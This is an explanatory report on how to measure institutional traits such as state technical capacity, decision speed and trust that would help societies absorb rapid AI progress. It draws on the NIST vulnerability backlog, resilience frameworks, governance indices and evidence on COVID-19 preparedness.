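# Measurable institutional traits that would help societies absorb very rapid AI progress

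## What does it mean for a society to absorb very rapid AI progress?

Agencies, courts, legislatures and public services take time to respond to a new technology. Their staff must learn what has changed, agree on a response and carry it out, and most of these institutions follow timetables set when technology changed more slowly. AI may now advance too fast for those timetables. How a society fares then depends partly on its institutional traits. These are lasting features of how its government or society works, such as the skill of its officials or the trust between its citizens, rather than any single policy or leader.

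A small case from the United States shows the problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal science agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws in software. Its analysts aimed to study every reported flaw and add a severity score and a list of affected products, so that a hospital or a bank could tell what to fix first. NIST gave up that aim on 15 April 2026. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST (2026) explained that reports had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its analysts had fallen behind even though they processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year.

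The number of newly disclosed security flaws then more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google's Threat Intelligence Group (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). At its record 2025 pace, NIST could process about 3,500 a month. In August, the agency asked the public 30 questions about how to rebuild its vulnerability database for an age of AI, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). By 18 November, the year's count of disclosed flaws had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

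AI is only part of the cause of NIST's backlog, which dates from early 2024, after vulnerability reports had been rising for years. The backlog has since grown considerably, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit flaws.

A society absorbs rapid AI progress when its essential functions continue, harm stays limited, it keeps the benefits of the technology, and people can still correct mistakes. NIST's response partly meets this standard. The agency still lists every flaw, and it has always prioritized those that attackers are known to exploit. Users can email NIST to request an analysis it has skipped, which gives them a modest way to correct mistakes. But NIST concedes that its new criteria may miss some flaws with serious effects, and whoever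 runs the software must now do much of the work of ranking the flaws NIST doesn't analyze.

The nearest established term is resilience. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written for governments, describes a resilient society as one that can resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms from AI. It uses "absorb" narrowly, to mean keeping critical functions running during a shock. Here, absorbing AI progress means having all four abilities and also gaining the benefits of AI. A country that banned every AI system might have few AI accidents of its own, but it would not have absorbed AI progress because it would miss those benefits.

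### Why start before the fast period

The database was already behind when the monthly number of new flaws doubled between January and August. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably cause far more drastic change, bringing a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research work AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year, because a given amount of computing power does roughly ten times as much work as it did a year earlier, and companies install about two and a half times as much of it. This growth has little effect on total research effort while the AI contribution is small, but once AI systems do about as much research as humans, the total begins to grow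 at close to the AI rate.

By one estimate, fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total research effort to rise 600-fold over the ten years. This figure allows for diminishing returns, since discoveries get harder to find and researchers who work in parallel duplicate one another's work. Even the conservative scenario in the same analysis, which assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing and that AI does not speed up its own improvement, yields a ten-million-fold rise.

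The argument is weakest on the parts of research that aren't thinking. Drug trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, and laboratories need equipment that somebody has to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to cover such obstacles, and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. That allowance is a rough guess, and anyone who thinks physical experiments slow research much more severely will expect slower progress. But even a much smaller acceleration would justify preparing, because it would outpace an agency whose output grows by less than 50% in a record year.

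On this account, acceleration is dangerous because it would be uneven. Technology would advance faster, but people would still think, learn and negotiate at the old speed, and elections and budgets would stay on their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century, with all its technology, while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If that century were compressed tenfold, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. A fast shock is a change that forces large decisions within days to months, before ordinary procedures would finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a series of such decisions, many of them hard to reverse, on matters such as new weapons or AI that helps a small group seize power.

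MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that societies have to improve slow-moving institutions before superintelligent AI arrives. A sceptic could answer that the first priority is to build superintelligent AI that reliably does what people intend, and then let it repair the institutions. They accept this reasoning for some problems, such as the search for drugs that an AI will soon find. They reject it for slow-moving institutions because some dangers will arrive before such an AI does, and some remedies take a long time that even a clever adviser can't shorten much. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn a subject before they can judge advice about it. Some agreements are also possible only early on. Two rival powers might agree now to share the gains from AI whichever of them leads, but the winner will have no reason to sign once the result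 is known. This part of their argument is stronger than the growth forecast because it depends mostly on how long institutions take to change.

### Vulnerability, coping and adaptation

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) borrows three terms from the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, a method for assessing how ready a country is for AI risks. A ransomware attack on a hospital can illustrate all three.

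Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society more likely to be harmed by a given shock. For example, a hospital is more vulnerable if it cannot admit patients without a network connection. Coping capacity means the resources and systems to respond and recover immediately after a shock, such as offline backups that let staff rebuild records without paying a ransom. It includes surge capacity, the ability to add expert staff and resources quickly in an emergency. Adaptive capacity is the ability to change policies and systems over the medium and long term so that later shocks do less harm. Requiring hospitals to report attacks builds adaptive capacity, provided that somebody reads the reports and changes the security requirements in response.

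A society can be strong in one of these and weak in another. For example, a country with excellent backups but no reporting of attacks may recover quickly each time but keep suffering the same attack.

### From noticing to correcting

These terms sort a society's strengths by when they matter, but they don't explain how a response comes about. For that, it helps to divide a response into six steps: people notice a change, judge what it means, decide what to do, carry out the decision, win the cooperation they need, and correct what went wrong. Bengio and colleagues use a shorter loop of the same kind (observe, orient, decide, act) to describe how governments can develop resilience measures by trial and revision. The six steps separate what a state can do alone from what it can do only with others.

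| Step | Trait it depends on most | Meaning of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Information integrity | The degree to which accurate information reaches those who must act, and to which they can tell it apart from false information |
| Judge | State technical capacity | The people, tools and access that enable a state to evaluate and use advanced technology |
| Decide | Decision speed | The time from a detectable signal to a binding decision, and from that decision to its effect |
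| Carry out | State capacity | A state's ability to carry out what it decides, for example to tax, staff, inspect and deliver; technical capacity is one part of it |
| Win cooperation | Trust | Interpersonal trust is the belief that most other people can be trusted; trust in government is confidence that it will act competently and honestly |
| Win cooperation | Coordination capacity | The ability of agencies, companies, publics and states to act together when each would rather others bore the cost |
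| Correct | Information integrity and decision speed, a second time | Accurate news of failure has to travel back, and someone has to act on it |

NIST had little trouble noticing its backlog, which was visible from early 2024. It had trouble judging, because it had too few skilled analysts to study each flaw. It was also slow to decide, and kept its aim of analysing everything for about two years after the backlog appeared.

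A failure at one step can waste strength at the others. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a government with excellent AI specialists gains little from them if its ministers take a year to act on their findings or the public ignores the result.

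Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks builds up slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to those risks. Deciding quickly is therefore most useful to a government that can judge well beforehand and reverse its decision afterwards.

The chain also complicates measurement. Nobody can observe a trait such as technical capacity directly, so researchers rely on an indicator, an observable quantity that stands for it. An indicator that looks reasonable can mislead if it leaves out the load. NIST's analysts processed a record number of flaws in 2025, yet the agency fell further behind. A composite index, a single score that weights and combines several indicators, can mislead by hiding a weakness in the average. A country with brilliant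 scientists and almost no public trust may get a respectable score and still fail when it needs people to cooperate. The test for any such measure is its predictive validity, which is how well a measure taken before an event forecasts the outcome.

### Benefits minus costs

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, that a country's gain from AI is its benefits minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He therefore disputes the assumption in most national AI strategies that adopting powerful AI early is the way to win. He expects the losses to continue, drawing on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that serious failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack for catching an error. AI agents, which act on their own and very fast, are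 entering systems that already fit that description.

If Jackson is right, the short race to build advanced AI is followed by a longer one, in which countries accumulate net benefits year after year. In his example, a runner-up gets the same technology later but has costs 5% lower than the winner's. If AI brings the winner a small net benefit, the runner-up eventually overtakes it. If AI brings the winner a small net cost, the winner's losses keep growing while the runner-up makes a slight gain.

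Jackson's curves are notional, and a little algebra shows when they would hold. Suppose the leader gains *b* a year in benefits and loses *c* a year in costs, and the rival starts *d* years later with the same benefits and costs 5% lower. As long as AI brings the leader a net benefit, the rival pulls ahead once the time since the leader's start exceeds

*d* × (1 + (*b* − *c*) / 0.05*c*).

With benefits of 100 and a delay of three years, that takes just over six years if costs are 95, and 243 years if costs are 20. So a slightly more resilient latecomer has a real chance if AI's costs are close to its benefits, but almost none if those costs are small. Jackson similarly says that resilience matters more as risks grow more severe and spread more easily.

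The argument also assumes that the latecomer obtains the technology and that the 5% is what remains after paying for resilience. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that a temporary lead could harden into permanent dominance, in which case the latecomer could not catch up. Jackson recommends that power grids and other infrastructure remain able to run without AI, and he grants that such fallbacks cost money to maintain and work less efficiently.

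### Who carries the burden

One political objection, which Simons and colleagues describe, is that talk of resilience can reinforce the idea that technological change is inevitable and pass responsibility to people downstream, who must then "adjust". They add that technology companies have used the word "resilience" in promotional material about their philanthropy and in arguing against regulation.

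The flaw database is an example of this. Companies ship software with flaws, AI helps attackers exploit them, and the burden falls on a public agency and then on its users. Funding is also lopsided. Bengio and colleagues put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion in 2024, while a grant programme at the UK AI Security Institute for protecting societal systems totals up to £4 million. The largest pledge they list, $25 billion, comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which is tied to a developer, and it also covers other causes. Because the benefits of resilience are spread widely, no single town or firm has much reason to pay for it.

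Bengio and colleagues treat resilience as one layer of "defence in depth", added to the safeguards that developers build into their systems. Societies need this layer because a developer can test a model carefully and still not foresee what happens when thousands of organisations connect it to their own systems and to one another's. Societies can prepare for rapid progress and also try to slow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who argue for preparing, also propose slowing the fastest period, partly through mandatory safety tests before release, and they think such rules would probably need international agreement to work. Simons and colleagues offer a method for assessing how a company's choices about AI agents help or hinder everyone else's ability to cope.

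Restraining AI developers and adapting to rapid AI progress also require the same traits. To do either, a government needs staff who can test a model, the ability to act quickly on what they find, and partners abroad who will keep to the same limits.

The objection is still valid as a warning about budgets and about easing demands on AI developers with the excuse that society seems resilient. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against harms from AI. A government that eased those demands would be replacing a safeguard with largely untested measures.

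## How can an institutional trait be measured before a shock?

Emergency planners usually use indicators to judge how well a town would cope with a flood it has never had. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to AI. Researchers first define the trait and explain how it should affect the outcome. They then choose stand-ins for the trait that can be observed and counted.

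Researchers can make mistakes both in defining a trait and in measuring it. Suppose a researcher measures state technical capacity by counting officials with computing degrees. That count leaves out tools and access, so a ministry full of computer scientists would score well even if no company let them test an unreleased model. Mistakes in the definition are harder to spot. If technical capacity means "whatever helps a country handle AI well", the trait is defined by the outcome, so measuring it can't be used to forecast that outcome.

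Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if a society did nothing to respond, which is precise but very hard to measure. They instead chose a definition based on background conditions, which overlaps with coping capacity. For example, a hospital's ordinary number of beds affects both how exposed a population is and how well it copes.

### Four kinds of evidence

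A researcher who wants to measure decision speed could consult government records, ask experts, survey the public or run a timed exercise.

Administrative records give dates, such as when an agency received the first warning and when it issued a binding order. These records are precise and inexpensive to collect, but they capture only formal actions. An agency that knows which date will be measured can issue an early order that has no practical effect. Some traits also leave few records. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) give corruption as the main example in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, because audits and prosecutions reveal only part of it.

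Expert ratings can cover institutions that most citizens never deal with, and they put countries on a common scale. But there are few raters, and their opinions may not be independent. Ideology and recent events can also sway them. Experts may rate a government as fast in general because it has just handled one crisis well, and if ten of them read the same account of that crisis, their ratings aren't ten separate pieces of evidence.

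Surveys are the most direct way to measure trust, since trust is a belief. But people may hold back on sensitive subjects, and they can't say much about a regulator they have never encountered. Surveys are also slow. Jiang and colleagues note that the World Values Survey, a large international study of beliefs, typically returns to a country only every eight years or so.

In a timed exercise, officials receive a simulated warning, perhaps that a new AI model can hack into power companies, and observers time their response. This comes closest to observing the trait directly. But nobody in the exercise has to defend the decision to voters or a court, and the organisers may pick a scenario they have already prepared for. Two countries' times are comparable only if both faced the same scenario.

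Because these errors differ, it helps to use more than one kind of evidence. If a government looks fast in the records but slow in the exercise, a researcher who used only one source would miss the discrepancy.

### A framework for AI risks, tried on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues sort their indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and apply them to AI-assisted cyberattacks and to chemical or biological attacks. The table shows a sample of the indicators.

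| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; share of firms that have had an incident | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of security specialists; how widely users install patches | Emergency plans; medical stockpiles; training for first responders |
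| Adaptive capacity | Supply of future security staff; standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term planning for health emergencies |

The vulnerability indicators that apply to both risks include national income, peace and democracy, and state capacity. The suggested measures of state capacity are tax revenue as a share of GDP, control of territory, and a skilled and impartial civil service. The sample indicators don't include trust or how long a government takes to make decisions. Gandhi and colleagues also considered adding loss of control over AI as a third risk but judged its definitions too undeveloped.

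They then filled in the framework for Australia from public sources, but gave the country no overall score. Much of the data was out of date or missing, and they found no cybersecurity index that published useful figures for its components. They also lacked a baseline, because they had not defined how much resilience is enough or collected the same data for other countries.

Many of their sources were rankings, and a high rank doesn't solve the baseline problem. Australia came second for oversight of risky biological research in the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for epidemics. But Australia scored only 50% and did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

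Indicators of the same trait also disagreed. Australia ranked fifth in the world for health system capacity, yet it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people against an average of 4.6 among the rich countries of the OECD. The International Telecommunication Union put it in the top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Some proxies were very loose. Gandhi and colleagues used Australia's 1.8 million accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers of every kind share code, as a proxy for the number of security specialists. They also reported a grade with an unknown margin of error, a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents when assessing it against a NATO standard.

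Although the framework can't yet produce a score, it already works as a checklist. The trial used it to identify four things that Australia could probably improve: its medical stockpiles, its controls and training for chemical and biological attacks, the security practices of its government bodies, and its supply of security staff.

The difference matters because Gandhi and colleagues hope AI developers will use such assessments to decide how much attention a model needs. They suggest that a model with some hacking ability might need less attention in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks. If the assessment overrated that country's resilience, the developer would relax safeguards that were still needed there.

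### The company version

In August 2026, Simons and colleagues adapted the framework from countries to companies that offer AI agents. Their version has 16 indicators. Four concern vulnerability, such as how much an agent may do without approval. Four concern coping, such as whether somebody can halt an agent or repair the harm it causes. The other eight concern adaptation, such as whether the company reports incidents publicly and lets outsiders test its agents.

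Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142 that were relevant to an indicator. The documents were strongest where resilience also helps Microsoft's business, as with security products and tools that give each agent a verifiable identity, and weaker where a commitment might disadvantage the company. Simons and colleagues found no promise of an emergency shutdown and no firm commitment to compensate people whom an agent harms.

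Counts can also mislead, as the trial shows. Risk thresholds had 25 matching passages, the most of any indicator, but the documents call for further review of models at the critical level and do not rule out deploying them. The repair of errors had 15 matches, mostly because Microsoft uses "remediation" to mean fixing a security problem. Simons and colleagues caught this by reading the passages. They suggest that later studies could use AI to code documents from hundreds of companies and give each company a scorecard, but those studies would need the same check.

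Public documents also can't show what a company does in private. A company may have commitments it hasn't published, or may not keep the ones it has. Simons and colleagues suggest that later work check whether independent coders assign the same passages to the same indicators, and whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or milder incidents. The second check would test predictive validity, and the country version needs a similar test.

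### General measures of government

General measures of government draw on much more data. The World Bank has published its Worldwide Governance Indicators since 1999, and they now cover more than 200 economies. They rate six things separately: citizens' voice and the accountability of government, political stability, government effectiveness, the quality of regulation, the rule of law and the control of corruption. Government effectiveness, the closest of the six to state capacity, reflects how people perceive public services, the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of the government's decisions.

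All the ratings rest on perceptions, which the World Bank takes from 35 surveys and expert assessments. Its statistical model treats each source as a noisy reading of something nobody can see. As Jiang and colleagues set it out, the rating *y* that a source gives a country is

*y* = *α* + *β*(*g* + *ε*),

where *g* is the true quality of governance, *ε* is the source's error, and *α* and *β* convert from the source's own scale. The model estimates how large each source's errors tend to be and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It also produces a margin of error, which shrinks as sources are added. Suppose each source's typical error is as large as the typical difference between countries. The 90% margin is then ±0.82 with three sources and ±0.55 with eight, on a scale that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5.

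That calculation treats the sources' errors as independent. The World Bank excludes expert assessments that openly draw on existing data, but experts can still share a prejudice. If they do, the true margin of error is wider than the published one.

Even going by the published margins of error, the indicators could not separate nearly 40% of all pairs of countries in 2024. They are also poor at detecting change. Between 2004 and 2024, about 65% of countries raised their score for government effectiveness, but only around 7% improved by more than the margins of error, and about 0.5% declined by that much. This test is strict, since the margins for the two years must not overlap at all, but a government that hired or lost 200 AI specialists would still probably see no clear change in its score. When a source has no new data, the World Bank carries the old figure forward, which further smooths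 out sudden changes. Jiang and colleagues therefore advise against using the indicators to judge particular reforms.

*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman, 2021) applies a similar statistical method to state capacity. It combines many indicators of a state's ability to raise revenue, keep order and administer its territory into yearly estimates for most countries from 1960 to 2015. These estimates are closer to what a state can do, since some of the indicators, such as tax revenue, are not opinions. But a state can be very good at collecting taxes and have nobody who can evaluate an AI model. General measures like these describe the conditions in which technical capacity develops, but they can't replace a measure of that capacity.

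### Is readiness for AI the same as the ability to absorb it?

AI readiness indexes look like a closer fit. The best known is the Government AI Readiness Index from the British organisation Oxford Insights. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assess 195 countries with 69 indicators in six groups: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public-sector use of AI, the wider development and spread of AI, and resilience. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies and measures digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation, and regulation.

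Both mainly concern whether a country can use AI well. Oxford Insights used to measure how ready a government was to use AI in public services, and now measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". Iida and colleagues include harm among the things a government has to manage. But only the resilience group focuses on absorbing the effects of AI, by handling social and economic disruption and preparing for new security risks.

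The same fact can count as a strength in one measure and a weakness in another. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), an announcement of Ukraine's rise in the index, the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated a score of 99.63% for digital public services. Gandhi and colleagues count reliance on digital services as a vulnerability. They point to July 2024, when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media, and cost the country more than a billion Australian dollars. Digital services can make a country richer and better run, but they also give it more to lose when they fail.

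Governments can also adopt AI faster than they learn to control it. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* draws on a survey of 60 economies, where officials often used AI informally and their access to the tools was outpacing formal guidance. Such governments may not be able to absorb the consequences, so readiness for AI is at most one part of the ability to absorb its effects. Adoption does help in some ways, because officials who use AI learn what it can do, and Gandhi and colleagues list AI tools for cyber defence among their signs of adaptive capacity.

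The total score can also conceal large differences. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt scored 100 for policy capacity, as did Australia, Serbia and the United Kingdom. Egypt scored 62.81 for resilience and only 57.5 overall, so it must have scored lower still in at least one other group. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) gives the Philippines almost the same total, 57.76, with 84.5 for policy capacity. Its scores for infrastructure and resilience were low, according to Cruz's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025). Designing a policy is a different ability from carrying it out, and is easier to document. Australia scored 100 for policy capacity, although only 15% of its government bodies had met their own security requirements a year earlier.

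Changes in rank are hard to interpret too. China ranked 23rd in 2024. Oxford Insights put it 6th in the version of the 2025 index published in December 2025, then 8th in the version that replaced that one in January 2026. But the 2024 edition, as the Tashkent Times described it, covered fewer countries and used 40 indicators in three groups, so part of the rise may come from the new method. Iida and colleagues themselves think China's rank understates its strength, because outsiders can't see much of what its government does.

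### How the weights decide the winner

Combining several traits into one score requires choosing a formula, and that choice can determine which country looks better prepared. For example, it could determine whether a hypothetical country with excellent specialists but slow procedures scores higher than one with weaker specialists that decides quickly.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capacity | 80 | 50 |
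| Decision speed | 40 | 70 |
| Trust | 60 | 65 |
| **Equal weights** | 60 | **61.7** |
| **Weights of 50%, 25% and 25%** | **65** | 58.75 |
| **Weakest trait sets the limit** | 40 | **50** |

With equal weights, B leads narrowly. If technical capacity counts for half the total, A leads by more than six points. A already overtakes B when technical capacity counts for about 37% instead of 33%, if the other two traits split the rest equally. No research on AI shocks is precise enough to show which of those two weights is right.

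The formula also affects how a government would spend its money. Raising A's technical capacity from 80 to 90 adds 3.3 points to its score with equal weights and 5 points with the heavier weight. If the weakest trait sets the limit, the same increase adds nothing, and A should spend on faster decisions instead.

Weights matter far less in the Worldwide Governance Indicators than in an index that combines technical capacity, speed and trust. When Jiang and colleagues weighted the sources equally instead of using the model's weights, the 2024 results correlated at 0.97 or higher with the originals. The sources for each rating mostly agree because they are all meant to measure the same thing, whereas scores for technical capacity, speed and trust can diverge widely. The World Bank doesn't combine its six ratings into a single score, partly because the result would be too broad to interpret.

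The weakest-trait rule fits the chain of steps from noticing to correcting, but it is probably too strict. A slow government with good specialists can draft emergency rules in advance, and a fast one without them can borrow experts from an ally or a university. The right formula would lie somewhere between an average and a minimum, and finding it would require evidence from real shocks. Until that evidence exists, the separate scores are more useful than any total. The World Bank similarly encourages users of its ratings to look at the individual indicators beneath each one.

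### Four tests of a good measure

A measure that is meant to help a society prepare should pass four tests.

The measurement has to exist before the shock, so a fair test uses the edition of the data that was available at the time rather than a later revision. In 2025, for example, the World Bank recalculated its governance ratings back to 1996 with a new method, using data from the whole period up to 2024. The rating for 2019 in today's tables is therefore not the one a government could have read in 2019. Expert ratings need particular care, since an expert who scores a government after a crisis already knows how the crisis turned out.

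The measure should also predict outcomes among countries with similar incomes and similar exposure to the shock. This test is harder and more useful than comparing rich countries with poor ones. Rich countries tend to have better-rated governments, better hospitals and more savings, so almost any measure of good government will seem to predict a good outcome in a sample that runs from the richest countries to the poorest. If the measure doesn't predict outcomes among similar countries, a government could learn as much from its GDP per person.

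A good measure is hard to manipulate. A government can publish an AI strategy in a few months, and a company can add a paragraph on human oversight to its website in an afternoon. Jiang and colleagues argue that perceptions are harder to manipulate than legal indicators, because a government can't raise them just by passing the laws an index tracks. A surprise exercise would be even harder to manipulate, provided outsiders write the scenario.

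Finally, the trait must be one that a government can change within a few years, and the measure must reflect the change. Measuring a fixed trait can still help with forecasting, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do before the shock. This test can conflict with the previous one, since the quickest things to change are often the easiest to fake. The most promising indicators are quick to improve but hard to fake, such as the number of staff who have evaluated an advanced model themselves, or the time a ministry takes to reach a binding decision in an unannounced drill.

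## Which traits helped countries in the COVID-19 pandemic?

COVID-19 gave planners a rare chance to check preparedness scores against a real shock. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019, at about the time the virus began to circulate. The people who compiled its scores therefore could not have known how the pandemic would turn out.

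The index used public documents to rate 195 countries from 0 to 100. Four of its six categories cover preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding quickly, and running a capable health system. A fifth covers compliance with international norms. The sixth, "risk environment", covers wider conditions such as effective government, social inclusion and trust in medical advice. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) reports that the United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Equatorial Guinea came last with 16.2.

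The World Health Organization (WHO) already had its own tool, the Joint External Evaluation, launched after the 2013–16 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. About 100 countries had volunteered for it by 2021. Evaluators check whether a country has the abilities that international health rules require, and the results feed into a national plan. Joint External Evaluation scores agree closely with Global Health Security index scores, with a correlation of 0.82 (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*).

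The top-ranked country, the United States, then fared badly. By early June 2021 it had suffered about 640,000 more deaths than expected, the largest number in the dataset that Karlinsky and Kobak (2021) describe in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*. The United States has a very large population, so its total alone proves little, but studies of many countries seemed to show the same thing.

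### Why better-scored countries seemed to do worse

Goldschmidt lists six studies based on data from March to October 2020. All six found that countries with higher scores did worse, usually measured by COVID-19 deaths per person. Where the studies gave a correlation, it was between 0.31 and 0.41. Haider and colleagues also found that neither set of scores predicted how soon a country found its first case.

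Part of the explanation is that countries with good laboratories and death registers record more of their COVID-19 deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared reported infections and deaths with estimates of the true totals up to the end of 2021. High-income countries had reported about 75% of their deaths and 28% of their infections, while sub-Saharan Africa had reported about 9% and 0.45%. A study that relies on reported deaths therefore makes countries with better records look worse by comparison.

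A population's age and the date the virus arrived also matter. COVID-19 kills mostly older people, and countries that score well tend to have older populations. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) examined the first wave in 85 countries. In simple correlations, higher scores in every index category included in the study were associated with a deadlier epidemic. With methods that could handle many overlapping factors, age mattered most and an early outbreak also mattered, while the index's contribution became almost negligible.

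The early studies also covered only the first part of the pandemic, and the pattern later reversed. Goldschmidt repeated the comparison at several dates for 20 European countries, which were similar enough in age and development to make it reasonably fair. The correlation between a country's score and its COVID-19 death rate was +0.52 in July 2020 and had disappeared by the end of that year. It was −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 at the end of 2021, meaning that better-prepared countries now tended to have fewer deaths. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020, but a year later they were among the five with the highest. Goldschmidt suggests that such countries looked well protected until the virus hit them hard.

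That answers the criticism that countries with higher scores did worse, but it doesn't show that the index is useful. An index that took more than two years to prepare should predict excess mortality (deaths from all causes above the expected number) better than GDP per person does. In July 2021, the index's correlation with excess mortality was −0.69, and GDP per person's was −0.71. With only 20 countries, the margin of error around either number runs from roughly −0.4 to −0.9, so the two are statistically indistinguishable.

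### What predicted infections in 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough test of the two preparedness scores. It covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, and examines separately how many people caught the virus and what share of infected people died. A death rate combines the two, but public cooperation probably matters more for the number of infections, and medical care for the share who die.

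Since most infections went unrecorded, Bollyky and colleagues used estimates of total infections from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. The institute modelled infections from deaths, hospital admissions and reported cases, using antibody surveys to work out how many infections each represented. The estimates ranged from 1 infection per 1,000 people in China to 988 in Afghanistan. Deaths per 1,000 infections ranged from 0.5 in Singapore to 16.6 in Portugal.

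They then standardised these figures by estimating what each country's rate would have been if it had matched the world average on factors its government couldn't easily control. For infections, they adjusted for the season, income per person, crowding, the share of people living less than 100 metres above sea level, and the number of local bat species that host related viruses, which is a rough sign of earlier exposure. For fatality, they adjusted first for age, which alone explained 47% of the differences between countries, and then for income, crowding, the bat measure, body weight, smoking, air pollution, lung disease and cancer. Portugal's fatality rate falls considerably after this adjustment because its population is old.

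They then compared the standardised rates with each of 28 indicators separately. Even if none of the indicators mattered, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance. Bollyky and colleagues therefore divided the threshold by 28, lowering it to 0.18%.

Neither preparedness score, nor any of its components, had a meaningful association with infections or fatality. Hospital beds, health spending and access to care didn't predict better outcomes either. The World Bank's rating of government effectiveness also had no meaningful association with outcomes, and neither did measures of state fragility, democracy, populism, income inequality and trust in science. This was a demanding test because it had already adjusted for income. If effective government helps make countries rich, the adjustment would also have removed some of its benefit.

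Higher interpersonal trust, higher trust in government and lower corruption were each associated with fewer infections, but none was associated with a lower share of infected people dying. Bollyky and colleagues estimated how much lower infections worldwide would have been if every country had had at least as much trust as Denmark, which they place at about the 75th percentile. Infections would have been 12.9% lower with that much trust in government (95% interval 5.7% to 17.8%) and 40.3% lower with that much interpersonal trust (24.3% to 51.4%). Both estimates assume that trust itself reduces infections, which this kind of comparison between countries can't establish.

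The two percentages can't be added, because each was calculated without accounting for the other kind of trust. Interpersonal trust is also closely associated with low corruption and equal incomes, so the 40.3% may include some of their effects. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained even with both kinds of trust included.

It is also unclear how trust would reduce infections. In richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, more trust went with more vaccination. But trust was already associated with fewer infections in the first ten months, when hardly anyone had been vaccinated. Smartphone data show that people's movements fell more in countries with little corruption, but Bollyky and colleagues report no such link for trust. Trusting populations may have worn masks more or isolated more carefully when ill, which phone data wouldn't show.

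If trust does help, a government needs some way to increase it. Bollyky and colleagues point to the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, where officials trained young community leaders, pastors and imams to check households for infected people every day. This suggests that a distrusted government can sometimes work through people the public already trusts, which is much quicker than earning trust itself.

### Does the index add anything to income?

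Ledesma and colleagues dispute the finding that preparedness scores failed. They measured each country's results over the first 100 or 300 days after its first reported case or death, before vaccines were widespread. They adjusted for income throughout. The table shows how the 300-day result changes with each correction to the death count.

| Deaths counted | Difference in death rate for a score 10% higher | 95% interval |
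|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | +9% | −2% to +22% |
| Estimated true total | −1% | −11% to +10% |
| Estimated true total, adjusted for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

A 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections after 100 days and 9.1% fewer after 300. Joint External Evaluation scores showed similar or stronger associations. Preparedness may matter most at the start, when a country has to rely on the laboratories and plans it already has.

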